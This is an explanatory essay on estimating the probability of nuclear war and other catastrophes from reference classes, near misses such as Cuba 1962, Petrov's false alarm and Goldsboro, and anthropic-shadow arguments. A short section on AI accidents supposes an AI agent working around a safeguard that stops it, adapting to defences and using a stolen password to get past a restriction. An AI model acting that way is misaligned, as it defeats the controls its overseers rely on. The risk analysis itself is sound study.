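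Even the 20 nuclear crises are a mixed group. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort such crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. They rate the risk as lowest where leaders have control and little incentive to go first, as in the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. They rate it as moderate where only one of the two dangers is present, as in Kargil and the Cuban missile crisis, and highest where both are present, as in a potential crisis between the United States and North Korea. Bell and Macdonald also expect leaders to enter the safest kind of crisis most readily, which would make it relatively common in the datasets. If they are right, an average over past crises understates the danger of the worst ones. Green, Long and colleagues (2019) debate how to do this sorting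 in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*.

In the larger dataset, Beardsley and colleagues found that states were more likely to answer escalation with escalation, and restraint with restraint, when the stakes were low. Behaviour in the many low-stakes crises may therefore be a poor guide to a crisis in which a state's existence is at risk, which is another reason for caution about pooling cases.

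### Using more than one class

The simplest remedy is to report estimates from several classes side by side, as the table does, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. But this still leaves the official without a single figure, and someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that produces it.

The analyst can get a single figure by weighting cases by similarity, for example by counting each of the four South Asian crises in full and each of the other 16 as a quarter of a case. That makes eight cases, and the Jeffreys estimate for the 2025 fighting becomes 5.6 per cent. The weights are a matter of judgement, but they are explicit, so a critic can change them and recalculate.

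In a hierarchical model, each class has its own rate, but the analyst assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a class with few cases also draws on data from the others. Suppose the 16 crises outside South Asia, with a Jeffreys estimate of 2.9 per cent, supply a starting estimate for South Asia with the weight of ten crises. Four South Asian crises without nuclear use then lower it to 2.1 per cent. If nuclear weapons had been used in one of the four, the estimate would have been 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from the four crises alone.

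With plenty of data, such as an insurer's thousands of claims in every region, a hierarchical model can estimate how much the classes differ and therefore how much each should borrow from the others. For nuclear crises, every class has zero events or one, so the analyst has to choose the amount of borrowing, as with the ten imaginary crises above. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly concludes that statistical methods in general can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

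### Extrapolating from smaller events

Another way to get more cases is to include smaller events of the same kind and estimate how quickly frequency falls as size increases. Seismologists estimate the frequency of great earthquakes partly from small ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used this approach to test whether an attack as large as those of 11 September 2001 was an outlier, given the record of other attacks. The September 11 attacks were nearly six times as deadly as the next largest in their data.

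1. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. Leaving it in would have let the event shape the curve they were using to judge it. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500.
2. They looked for the point above which a simple curve fits the data well, because only the upper tail matters for large events. It was about ten deaths, and 994 attacks were at least that deadly.
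3. They fitted a power law to the tail, in which the probability of x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and found α to be about 2.4. The chance that an attack in the tail kills at least x people is then (x/10)^(−1.4), so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. For 2,749 deaths the chance is about 1 in 2,600.
4. They calculated the chance of at least one such attack among all those in the tail. With 994 attacks it is 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994, or about 32 per cent.
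5. They allowed for error in the fitted curve by resampling. A computer drew a new set of attacks at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, then refitted the curve and recalculated the chance. After 10,000 rounds the average was 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 20 to 41. When they also re-estimated where the tail began, the average was 35 per cent and the interval 18 to 67.
6. They repeated the work with two other curves that fitted the data about equally well. A stretched exponential gave 19 per cent and a log-normal 11.

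Their estimate was therefore 11 to 35 per cent over the 40 years. Even the lowest figure is high enough to reject the idea that the attack was a statistical freak, but the range is much less useful as a precise estimate. A different database gave 53 per cent, with an interval of 12 to 85. For attacks in economically developed countries, the result was 3 per cent when they fitted all deadly attacks and 23 per cent when they fitted only those with at least ten deaths. So the estimate depends on which smaller attacks are included in the fit, which is another form of the reference class problem.

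Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on how many attacks there would be. They put the chance of another attack that large at 4 to 12 per cent with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. Their method cannot predict the number of attacks. It also assumes that one stable process generates attacks of every size, which they say it would be foolish to believe in a very strong sense.

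Tail extrapolation from past wars estimates the chance that a war will kill a given number of people. This differs from the chance of nuclear use, which could kill a few thousand people or hundreds of millions. The further the curve extends beyond the data, the more the estimate depends on old wars resembling new ones. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a forum post, extends the curve to extinction. One commenter objected that about a third of the wars in the underlying dataset took place before 1900, when a war across three or four continents was not possible.

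### Whether the long peace is a trend

Researchers also disagree about whether the assumption of a stable process holds for the years since 1945. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random at a constant rate. The two world wars belong in the reference class for the next war if that is still true, but they may not if something changed after 1945.

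Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's risk of dying by violence has fallen greatly over the centuries. He and others see the absence of another world war, often called the long peace, as part of a real decline. Possible causes include nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions.

Cirillo and Taleb disagreed in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which analyzed 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. They found that large wars in the last 500 years arrived at random, with no visible trend. They also found that the sizes of wars vary so much that any historical record probably lacks the rarest and largest ones, so its average is likely to be too low. After capping a war's deaths at the number of people alive, they estimated that the true average is at least 1.5 times the observed one. Cirillo later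 wrote in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could have arisen by chance. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of his 95 wars. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He kept the dates of all the wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the whole record, so that any trend would be due to chance. In 62 per cent of the simulations, the history included a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He calculated that the recent pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant. His constant-risk model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

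The 62 per cent figure covers a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. Pinker's supporters could reply that they have independent reasons to single out the years after 1945, when nuclear weapons and the United Nations arrived. At a constant rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in one particular 64-year period is about 15 per cent. Separate rates for the years before and after 1940 make the observed counts about three times as likely as a single rate does, though two rates chosen after the fact will always fit at least as well as one. This is weak evidence of a decline, and Clauset says that his results rule out only a dramatic one.

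Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found stronger signs of change. They used an algorithm, first tested on artificial data, that divides the series of wars wherever the distribution of deaths seems to shift, with a penalty for each extra division. It placed breaks at around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. The break around 1950 supports Pinker's side, but four breaks in two centuries suggest that a peaceful period may not last.

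The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at many measures of war and found no long-term decline in any. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, he also found that small wars are as likely as ever to become very large. Assuming 50 wars a century, he estimated a roughly 13 per cent chance that at least one war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. That threshold is at least 70 million deaths, compared with under 17 million in Clauset's calculation, so the two estimates don't conflict.

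Pinker and Clauset disagree partly about what to measure. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which is reasonable for estimating one person's risk. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars stay as frequent and as deadly as before. Clauset accepts in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that an individual's risk has fallen, and he sees no contradiction with his own result.

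For the chance of nuclear war, the frequency of wars between great powers matters more than either measure. At the old rate of two a century, the chance of having none in the 73 years since Korea is 23 per cent, so that rate is still plausible. If the true rate has halved, the estimate in the last row of the table falls from 1.0 to 0.5 per cent a year. The long-peace dispute therefore matters less to that estimate than the 50 per cent chance of nuclear use, which rests on just two wars.

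### Classes for AI accidents

An AI accident of a new type has no obvious reference class. One candidate is the early accidents of other technologies. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 because engineers had underestimated metal fatigue. The accident at Three Mile Island came far earlier than the official study had implied. The argument for this class is that AI developers are also releasing systems before anyone has much experience of how they fail. But the famous examples are a biased sample, because people mostly remember the technologies that began with disasters. Engineers also had decades to learn from reactors of similar design, whereas developers replace AI models within months, and one model's accident-free record may not apply to the next.

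Software failures are a closer comparison, since AI systems are software and many copies can share one flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An accident rate that assumed machines fail independently would not have accounted for so many failing at once. Software failures are also common enough, and varied enough in size, to attempt a tail extrapolation like Clauset and Woodard's. But an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, may look for a way around a safeguard that stops it, which ordinary software doesn't do.

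Deliberate attacks are a better comparison for an AI agent pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, because such an agent might adapt to defences as attackers do. If a person uses AI to cause harm, the incident is a deliberate attack, so past attacks are an obvious place to start. The comparison is weaker for an accident with no human attacker. The number of terrorist attacks depends on how many people want to carry them out, and nobody knows how often an AI agent will acquire a harmful goal. The terrorism forecasts ranged from 4 to 94 per cent largely because the number of future attacks was uncertain, and the number of future agent runs is at least as hard to predict.

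The right reference class also depends on the incident. A trading agent that misreads a price and sells everything is more like a software failure, while one that uses a stolen password to get past a restriction is more like an insider attack. When an incident has elements of both, an analyst can divide it into steps, using software failures to estimate the chance of the initial error and insider attacks to estimate the chance of getting past a safeguard.

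## Nuclear near misses

A near miss is an event that went part of the way towards a catastrophe and stopped. Counting only the years, crises or wars that ended in nuclear use does not distinguish a near miss from an event that never began to escalate. Both 1962 and 1972 count as years without nuclear use, yet hardly anyone thinks they were equally dangerous.

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Counting from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, he had seen 66 tails in a row. The coin is probably weighted heavily towards tails if every toss fell flat at once, but less heavily if some tosses teetered on edge first, as in a near miss.

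His practical example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Until July 2000 it had never had a fatal crash, so by that measure no airliner was safer. One crash then made it statistically the most dangerous airliner, because it had flown so little. A tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Before that crash, Concorde's tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than 10 per cent of the failures had punctured a tank.

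Suppose a fleet has made about 80,000 flights without a crash but has had six punctured fuel tanks. By the rule of three, the crash-free record only limits the chance of a crash to at most about 1 in 27,000 per flight. Punctures happen about once in 13,000 flights, so for them to cause fewer than one crash per million flights, fewer than one puncture in 75 would have to end in a crash. Engineers could have tested in advance whether that was the case, using data on fuel fires in other aircraft.

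### How regulators score a reactor incident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored near misses at reactors since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts use a risk model of the plant that sets out which combinations of failures would damage the core. They mark the equipment that failed and give everything else its ordinary chance of working. The model then gives the chance that the incident would have led to core damage, called the conditional core damage probability.

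An incident's score is the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage. Incidents that score at least one in a million count as precursors, and those that score at least one in a thousand count as significant precursors. Three Mile Island scores 1 because the core melted. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which started when a worker used a candle to check for air leaks, scores about 0.2. Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had corroded almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, scores about 0.006. Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a rough accident rate, in which twenty incidents that score 0.05 each count as much as one accident.

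Engineers dispute even these scores. The programme's first report, in 1982, implied severe core damage about once every few hundred reactor-years, but a nuclear industry review estimated a much lower rate.

Nuclear crises are harder to score than equipment failures in a reactor. Hellman points out that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary continuously in severity, and it is often unclear which of two was worse. The risk of an accident with the weapons themselves is closer to the reactor case. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan reports that the US government seems to assess this risk much as it does for civilian reactors. Most of the details are classified, and Rowan suspects that the assessments give too little weight to human error and judgement.

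### Which incidents count

The political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to do much of the early archival work on near misses for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found, for example, that during the Cuban crisis an intruding bear at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. Sagan thought his cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", because they had been so hard to find.

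Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London institute Chatham House. They looked for cases in which someone contemplated nuclear use and it nearly happened through misjudgement or misperception, so they left out weapons accidents. They also left out the 1961 Berlin crisis because they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven it.

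Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list a much wider range of incidents. Their 60 include the Second World War, the Cuban missile crisis and an attempt by Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist. They did not score how close each incident came to nuclear war, on the grounds that historians disagree about it. They also warn that their search was more thorough for some kinds of incident than for others, and that American incidents are probably over-represented.

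The two lists give very different rates. The 59 incidents after 1945 come to about 0.8 a year, while the 13 cases come to about one every three years. Four of the 13 fall in October and November 1962. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges in a later paper that there is still much debate about what counts as a near miss.

Counting near misses without judging how close they came adds almost nothing to the estimate. As with crises, the number of cases cancels out, so the Jeffreys estimate is about 0.6 per cent a year whether we count 13 cases or 59, the same as from the clean years alone. Any further information has to come from the details of how each incident stopped.

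### Cuba, October 1962

The Americans who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how close it came. Kennedy put the odds between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, while Bundy put them at one in a hundred. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered thinking he might not live out the week. They may have disagreed partly because they had different events in mind, since Kennedy spoke of war and Dillon of a nuclear exchange. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) accepts that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a president would begin a confrontation while believing the odds were that bad.

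None of them knew at the time that the Soviet Union had put battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, which became public only in 1992. McNamara later said that invading troops would "almost surely" have been attacked with nuclear weapons. If he was right, Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred can be correct only if the chance of an invasion was also no more than about one in a hundred.

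A US invasion of Cuba seems to have been a real possibility during the 1962 missile crisis. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and someone had drafted a speech for him announcing that the strikes had taken place. Lewis and colleagues report that on 27 October British military chiefs heard that the Americans planned to invade in two days. But McNamara may have overstated the chance that an invasion would have led to nuclear war, because Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use the nuclear weapons there without permission.

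The American public did not learn about the submarine B-59 until 2002. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow about the practice charges, but nobody had told the crew. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might already have begun. According to one crew member, Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready, and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

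Hellman suggests that a chance of about 25 per cent is not unreasonable for this incident, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. The evidence for that figure is weak. Lewis and colleagues write that a launch needed the consent of three officers, and Baum and colleagues found that sources conflict on whether the crew could fire at all without orders from Moscow. The submarine's communications officer later said that they had never been close to launching the torpedo intentionally. On another submarine, B-130, the captain ordered torpedoes readied mainly for show, because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating, so an order to prepare a weapon is poor evidence that the officer meant to use it.

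On the same day that B-59 came under attack, an American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and two American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the heightened alert, the American fighters' only air-to-air missiles had nuclear warheads, and each pilot could physically fire them alone. The Soviet and American fighters never met. Nobody in Washington had decided to take this risk, so it could hardly have been part of the president's estimate. Anyone reassessing that estimate today also has to include it, along with whatever other incidents from that week remain secret.

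### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. If the report was true, Soviet leaders had perhaps eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov doubted it because, under Soviet doctrine, an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because he could not confirm any missile trails. He treated the alert as a false alarm and had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert.

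Accounts differ about what he told his superiors. Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report the matter, while Lewis and colleagues write that he reported it as a false alarm. If he did report it, his superiors had a chance to question his judgement; otherwise the outcome depended on him alone.

For the alert to start a war, the duty officer would also have had to report it as genuine, and the leadership would have had to launch in response. If half of all duty officers would have reported it as genuine, and the leadership would then have launched one time in 50, the chance of nuclear war that night was 1 per cent. Both rates are invented, but someone who puts the chance at 25 per cent has to believe that the leadership would have launched at least one time in four, even if every officer would have passed the alert on. Podvig, an expert on Russian forces, doubts that Soviet commanders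 would have acted on a satellite warning without confirmation from ground radar. However, the Soviet leadership feared an American first strike that autumn, which would have made a false warning easier for them to believe.

American false alarms got further up the chain of command. In November 1979 a live warning computer ran a training tape showing a Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip produced warnings of a large attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about a minute from informing President Jimmy Carter when he learned in a third telephone call that no other sensor had detected the missiles. Independent sensors exposed the error in both cases, which is evidence that the safeguards work. The frequency of such alarms is also a natural input for models of accidental war.

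### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) reconstructs what happened to one of them from an official review and an internal film by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American bombs.

1. The aircraft twisted as it broke up and pulled out the bomb's arming pin. Designers had set the pin so that it could come out only sideways, to prevent an accidental release.
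2. As the bomb fell out of the bay, a generator inside it supplied power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to safe, so the bomb did not explode.

Baum and colleagues count five failures among six safety devices, and Rowan counts three among four. A single event, the break-up of the aircraft, defeated nearly all the protection at once, although both counts make the failures sound independent. Once the pin was out, the later steps followed from the bomb falling freely, just as they would have in a real attack.

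How close the bomb came to exploding depends on how reliable the last switch was. The Sandia engineers say in their film that switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in about thirty other incidents. The chance of failure would be 10 per cent if there had been 300 opportunities for it, but 0.1 per cent if there had been 30,000. Without knowing the number of opportunities, we can conclude from the thirty incidents only that the switch could fail. The engineers say some people could conclude that "the bomb worked exactly like designed", and others that only one switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

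An explosion of about four megatons would have been a disaster for North Carolina, but it would not necessarily have started a war. Wellerstein thinks a single bomb there would have made an odd first strike. An estimate of the chance of war must therefore also include the probability that American leaders would have mistaken the accident for an attack if the bomb had exploded.

### Whether the estimates add up

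People who study near misses one at a time often give them a high probability of leading to nuclear war. In the Rationally Speaking podcast episode *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), host Julia Galef said she would have given many of them a chance of perhaps 25 per cent. But with so many near misses, the absence of a nuclear war then looks very surprising, which made her doubt her ability to assign the probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that very large totals suggest something is going wrong in the estimation. He said the task was extremely difficult and that very little had been written about how to do it.

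Suppose there were eight near misses, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all eight would be 0.75^8, or about 10 per cent. If the chance of war were 5 per cent each time, it would be about 66 per cent. Someone who initially thought 25 and 5 per cent equally plausible should now give the higher figure only about a 13 per cent chance of being right. On these assumptions, the higher estimate is probably too high, though the world may instead have been lucky.

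Estimates of the chance that a near miss would have escalated might be too high because analysts choose the most alarming incidents to study, and an incident can seem alarming partly because the surviving account exaggerates it. This selection will make the estimates too high on average even if nobody is biased about incidents in general.

The 25 per cent could also express ignorance about something the incidents share, such as whether any officer would fire without clear orders. The outcomes are then not independent, and the chance of getting through all eight could be well above 10 per cent. But each escape would also be evidence that officers hold back, so an analyst who reasons this way can't keep assigning 25 per cent to each new incident.

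The check limits the combined risk of all the incidents more than the risk of any one. If one crisis had a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war and seven other incidents had 5 per cent each, the chance of no war would still be 42 per cent. Kennedy's estimate is therefore easily consistent with there having been no war, provided that most of the other incidents were much less dangerous. If the 59 post-war incidents that Baum and colleagues list had an average chance above about 5 per cent, the chance of no war would be less than 5 per cent. Survivorship bias might also explain a record of many near misses and no catastrophe, because only survivors can compile one, but an error in the estimates is the simpler explanation to try first.

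### Luck or working safeguards

Tertrais (2017), in *On the brink*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rated them between "not-so-close" and "very distant". He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent, and that luck therefore does not explain why none of these events led to nuclear use. Lewis and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from many of the same events. They think the world has been lucky that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

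Both sides agree that people repeatedly chose caution, but they disagree about whether the next person in the same position would. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, argued in 2017 that an escape is due to luck when it depended on something outside the control of the people managing the weapons, or on their controls failing. Disobedience counts as luck under this definition, because a system that relies on officers breaking its rules isn't working as designed. He thinks officials and scholars who ignore luck become overconfident about managing the next crisis. A defender of the system could reply that armed forces select and train officers for sound judgement, so they deserve some credit for Petrov's scepticism.

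A few incidents tested two people at once. In November 1962 a secret telephone signal, meant to warn of an imminent Soviet attack, reached both a British and an American intelligence officer in Moscow. The Soviet authorities had arrested Oleg Penkovsky, the spy who was supposed to give the signal. The British officer guessed this and told nobody. The American passed the warning on, and his superiors checked it before taking any drastic action. The outcome did not depend on which man received the call, which is evidence that a safeguard worked.

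In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an order from his American superior because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Since one of the two generals would have gone ahead, Hellman estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that another general would have obeyed. Two generals are a very small sample, but their disagreement suggests that caution depended on who held the post.

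When equipment prevents a disaster, engineers can check whether the part that held has failed elsewhere and whether it had a backup. The Goldsboro bomb was worse on both counts than the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Switches like the last one preventing its detonation had operated by accident before, and there was no further safeguard. In the false alarms, several independent sensors could show that a computer's warning was wrong.

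An estimate of today's risk should also give less weight to near misses whose causes were later fixed. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, after several crashes, which removed one way that an accident like Goldsboro could happen again. However, some safeguards create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed near the Thule radar station in Greenland that year was there partly to confirm whether the station had come under attack. If one of its bombs had exploded, the explosion could have looked like an attack on the station.

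### Secrecy and late disclosure

Information about the Cuban missile crisis took 30 and 40 years to come out, and the full story of Petrov's false alarm also took many years. If important incidents typically stay secret for decades, the list for the years since about 2000 is incomplete, and a fall in recent near misses would be weak evidence that the danger has fallen. None of the 13 Chatham House cases involves China, France or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues caution against treating a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety, and against penalising Britain and the United States for releasing more information than other states.

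Later research can make an incident look less serious. In 1952 President Harry Truman claimed to have forced Stalin's troops out of Iran six years earlier with an ultimatum, and the story grew to include a nuclear threat. Later researchers found no evidence that he had issued any ultimatum. A former missile operator on Okinawa says that his unit received a mistaken order to launch 32 nuclear missiles during the Cuban crisis, but others dispute his account. The two collections disagree even on basic facts, dating the false Penkovsky warning twenty days apart. An analyst who adds incidents as they come to light but never removes discredited ones will overestimate the risk.

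### How people react to a near miss

Near misses can also change the risk itself by changing how people later behave. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer, even when the statistical risk has not changed. In one of their experiments, people decided whether a Mars rover should drive on despite the danger of a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms were more willing to drive on, although that knowledge gave them no good reason to think the danger was smaller.

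The same thing happens with more familiar dangers. In studies from 2011 reported by Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against the next hurricane or flood after a near miss.

How people react to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but can become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon-Merrill also stresses, in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, that the nature of the near miss matters.

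These experiments involved rovers and storms, and leaders who have faced a nuclear crisis may react differently. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban crisis, which fits Nye's view that the scare made war less likely. Routine false alarms are less frightening and probably easier to dismiss. The training-tape incident happened in November 1979, and the faulty chip set off the next alarms seven months later. Between the two, a State Department official wrote that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

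## Whether survival biases the record

People killed in a nuclear war can't count near misses or years without such a war. Critics of these counts often say that survivors see a biased record, but this can mean two different things.

Ordinary survivorship bias arises when the person counting cases never sees some of them. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. The diet may still be bad for the heart, because anyone it killed could not be in the group. Lists of nuclear near misses have the same bias. The Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with nuclear missiles aboard, and nobody survived to explain why, whereas men from B-59 lived to describe what happened. Governments keep other incidents secret, and some incidents went unrecorded.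 Research can partly correct this bias. The bias hardly affects the count of nuclear wars, because no government could hide one.

The anthropic objection is that people will always find that their own species has survived, however dangerous its past was, because nobody would be left to notice if everyone had died. On this view, a record without catastrophe is no evidence that the past was safe, and finding more historical records would not help. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, distinguishes selection effects caused by the limits of an instrument, such as a fishing net, from those that arise because every observation needs an observer. Burock (2005), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, denies that observers are special and argues that the same reasoning applies to anything subject to uncertain selection.

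### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the objection into a formula. The shadow is their name for the possible histories that no observer could look back on, and they argue that it makes people underestimate past risks. They consider one past period in which a catastrophe had probability P. If it happened, it left observers with probability Q. Today's observers must then have one of two histories: no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or a catastrophe that spared them, with probability PQ. By Bayes' theorem,

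chance of a past catastrophe, given that observers exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. If the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that observers survive it (Q) is 0.1, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, 50 would have one that observers survived, and 450 would have one that left no observers. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still had observers would have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times the frequency those observers would see.

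This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. They treat erosion and other losses of evidence as a separate, additional bias. They focus mainly on natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and say little about how the shadow would affect estimates of nuclear war.

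The arithmetic is correct, but the formula gives what survivors will see for a known P, whereas an analyst wants to infer P from the record.

### A limit from the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) describe the same problem in physics in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Some people feared that a particle collider might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions without destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that we would find ourselves on an intact planet even if such events typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years.

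To get round this, they used the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, because observers could have found themselves on a planet that formed earlier. If catastrophes strike a region once every τ years on average, the chance that it is still intact after time t is e^(−t/τ). They multiplied the estimated rate at which habitable planets formed at each date by this factor. When τ is short, nearly all planets with observers formed early, and one that formed as late as ours would be very unlikely. They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent.

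The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that the factor is wrong for most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss. At a constant rate of catastrophes, a planet's chance of lasting its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so its date of formation is no evidence about the rate. The factor is right only if an early catastrophe also stops planets from forming later. Vacuum decay could do that, so the argument may still work for it, but an asteroid could not.

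Thomas thinks the indirect argument was unnecessary even for vacuum decay. The fact that our region has lasted 13.7 billion years sets a stricter limit, ruling out a τ below about 4.5 billion years at the same 95 per cent level. Neither figure helps estimate the risk of nuclear war. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that only certain technologies make possible, and give nuclear annihilation as an example.

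### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas's main argument is that survival affects an estimate in two ways that cancel out. Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods, Q is again 0.1, and P is either 1/2 or 1/11.

1. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14 per cent if P is 1/2 and 39 per cent if P is 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 280.
2. Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39 per cent if P is 1/2 and 10 per cent if P is 1/11. Given survival, the count favours the higher rate by a factor of about 3.9.
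3. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 280 divided by 3.9, or about 72.

A geologist who ignored survival and asked only how likely each rate was to produce one eruption in 11 periods would also get 72. The results match exactly because, once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none was fatal depends only on Q, so survival gives no further information about P. On Thomas's reading, the claim that people underestimate the risk 5.5-fold uses the second step without the first. Thomas compares this to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

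Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill could have looked at the Earth and found it dead, so survival doesn't bias what she sees, and she should estimate the eruption rate by counting the eruptions in the geological record. Jack has the same record. His only extra information is that he is Jack, which is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so he should reach the same estimate. Thomas holds that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

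The analogy with a fishing net is misleading for the same reason. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so its catch is normally no evidence about small ones. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Human survival resembles the designed net, because a long line of generations is less likely where fatal eruptions are common. Similarly, if the researcher in the diet study had picked the ten people when they were young, all ten reaching 100 would be good evidence for the diet.

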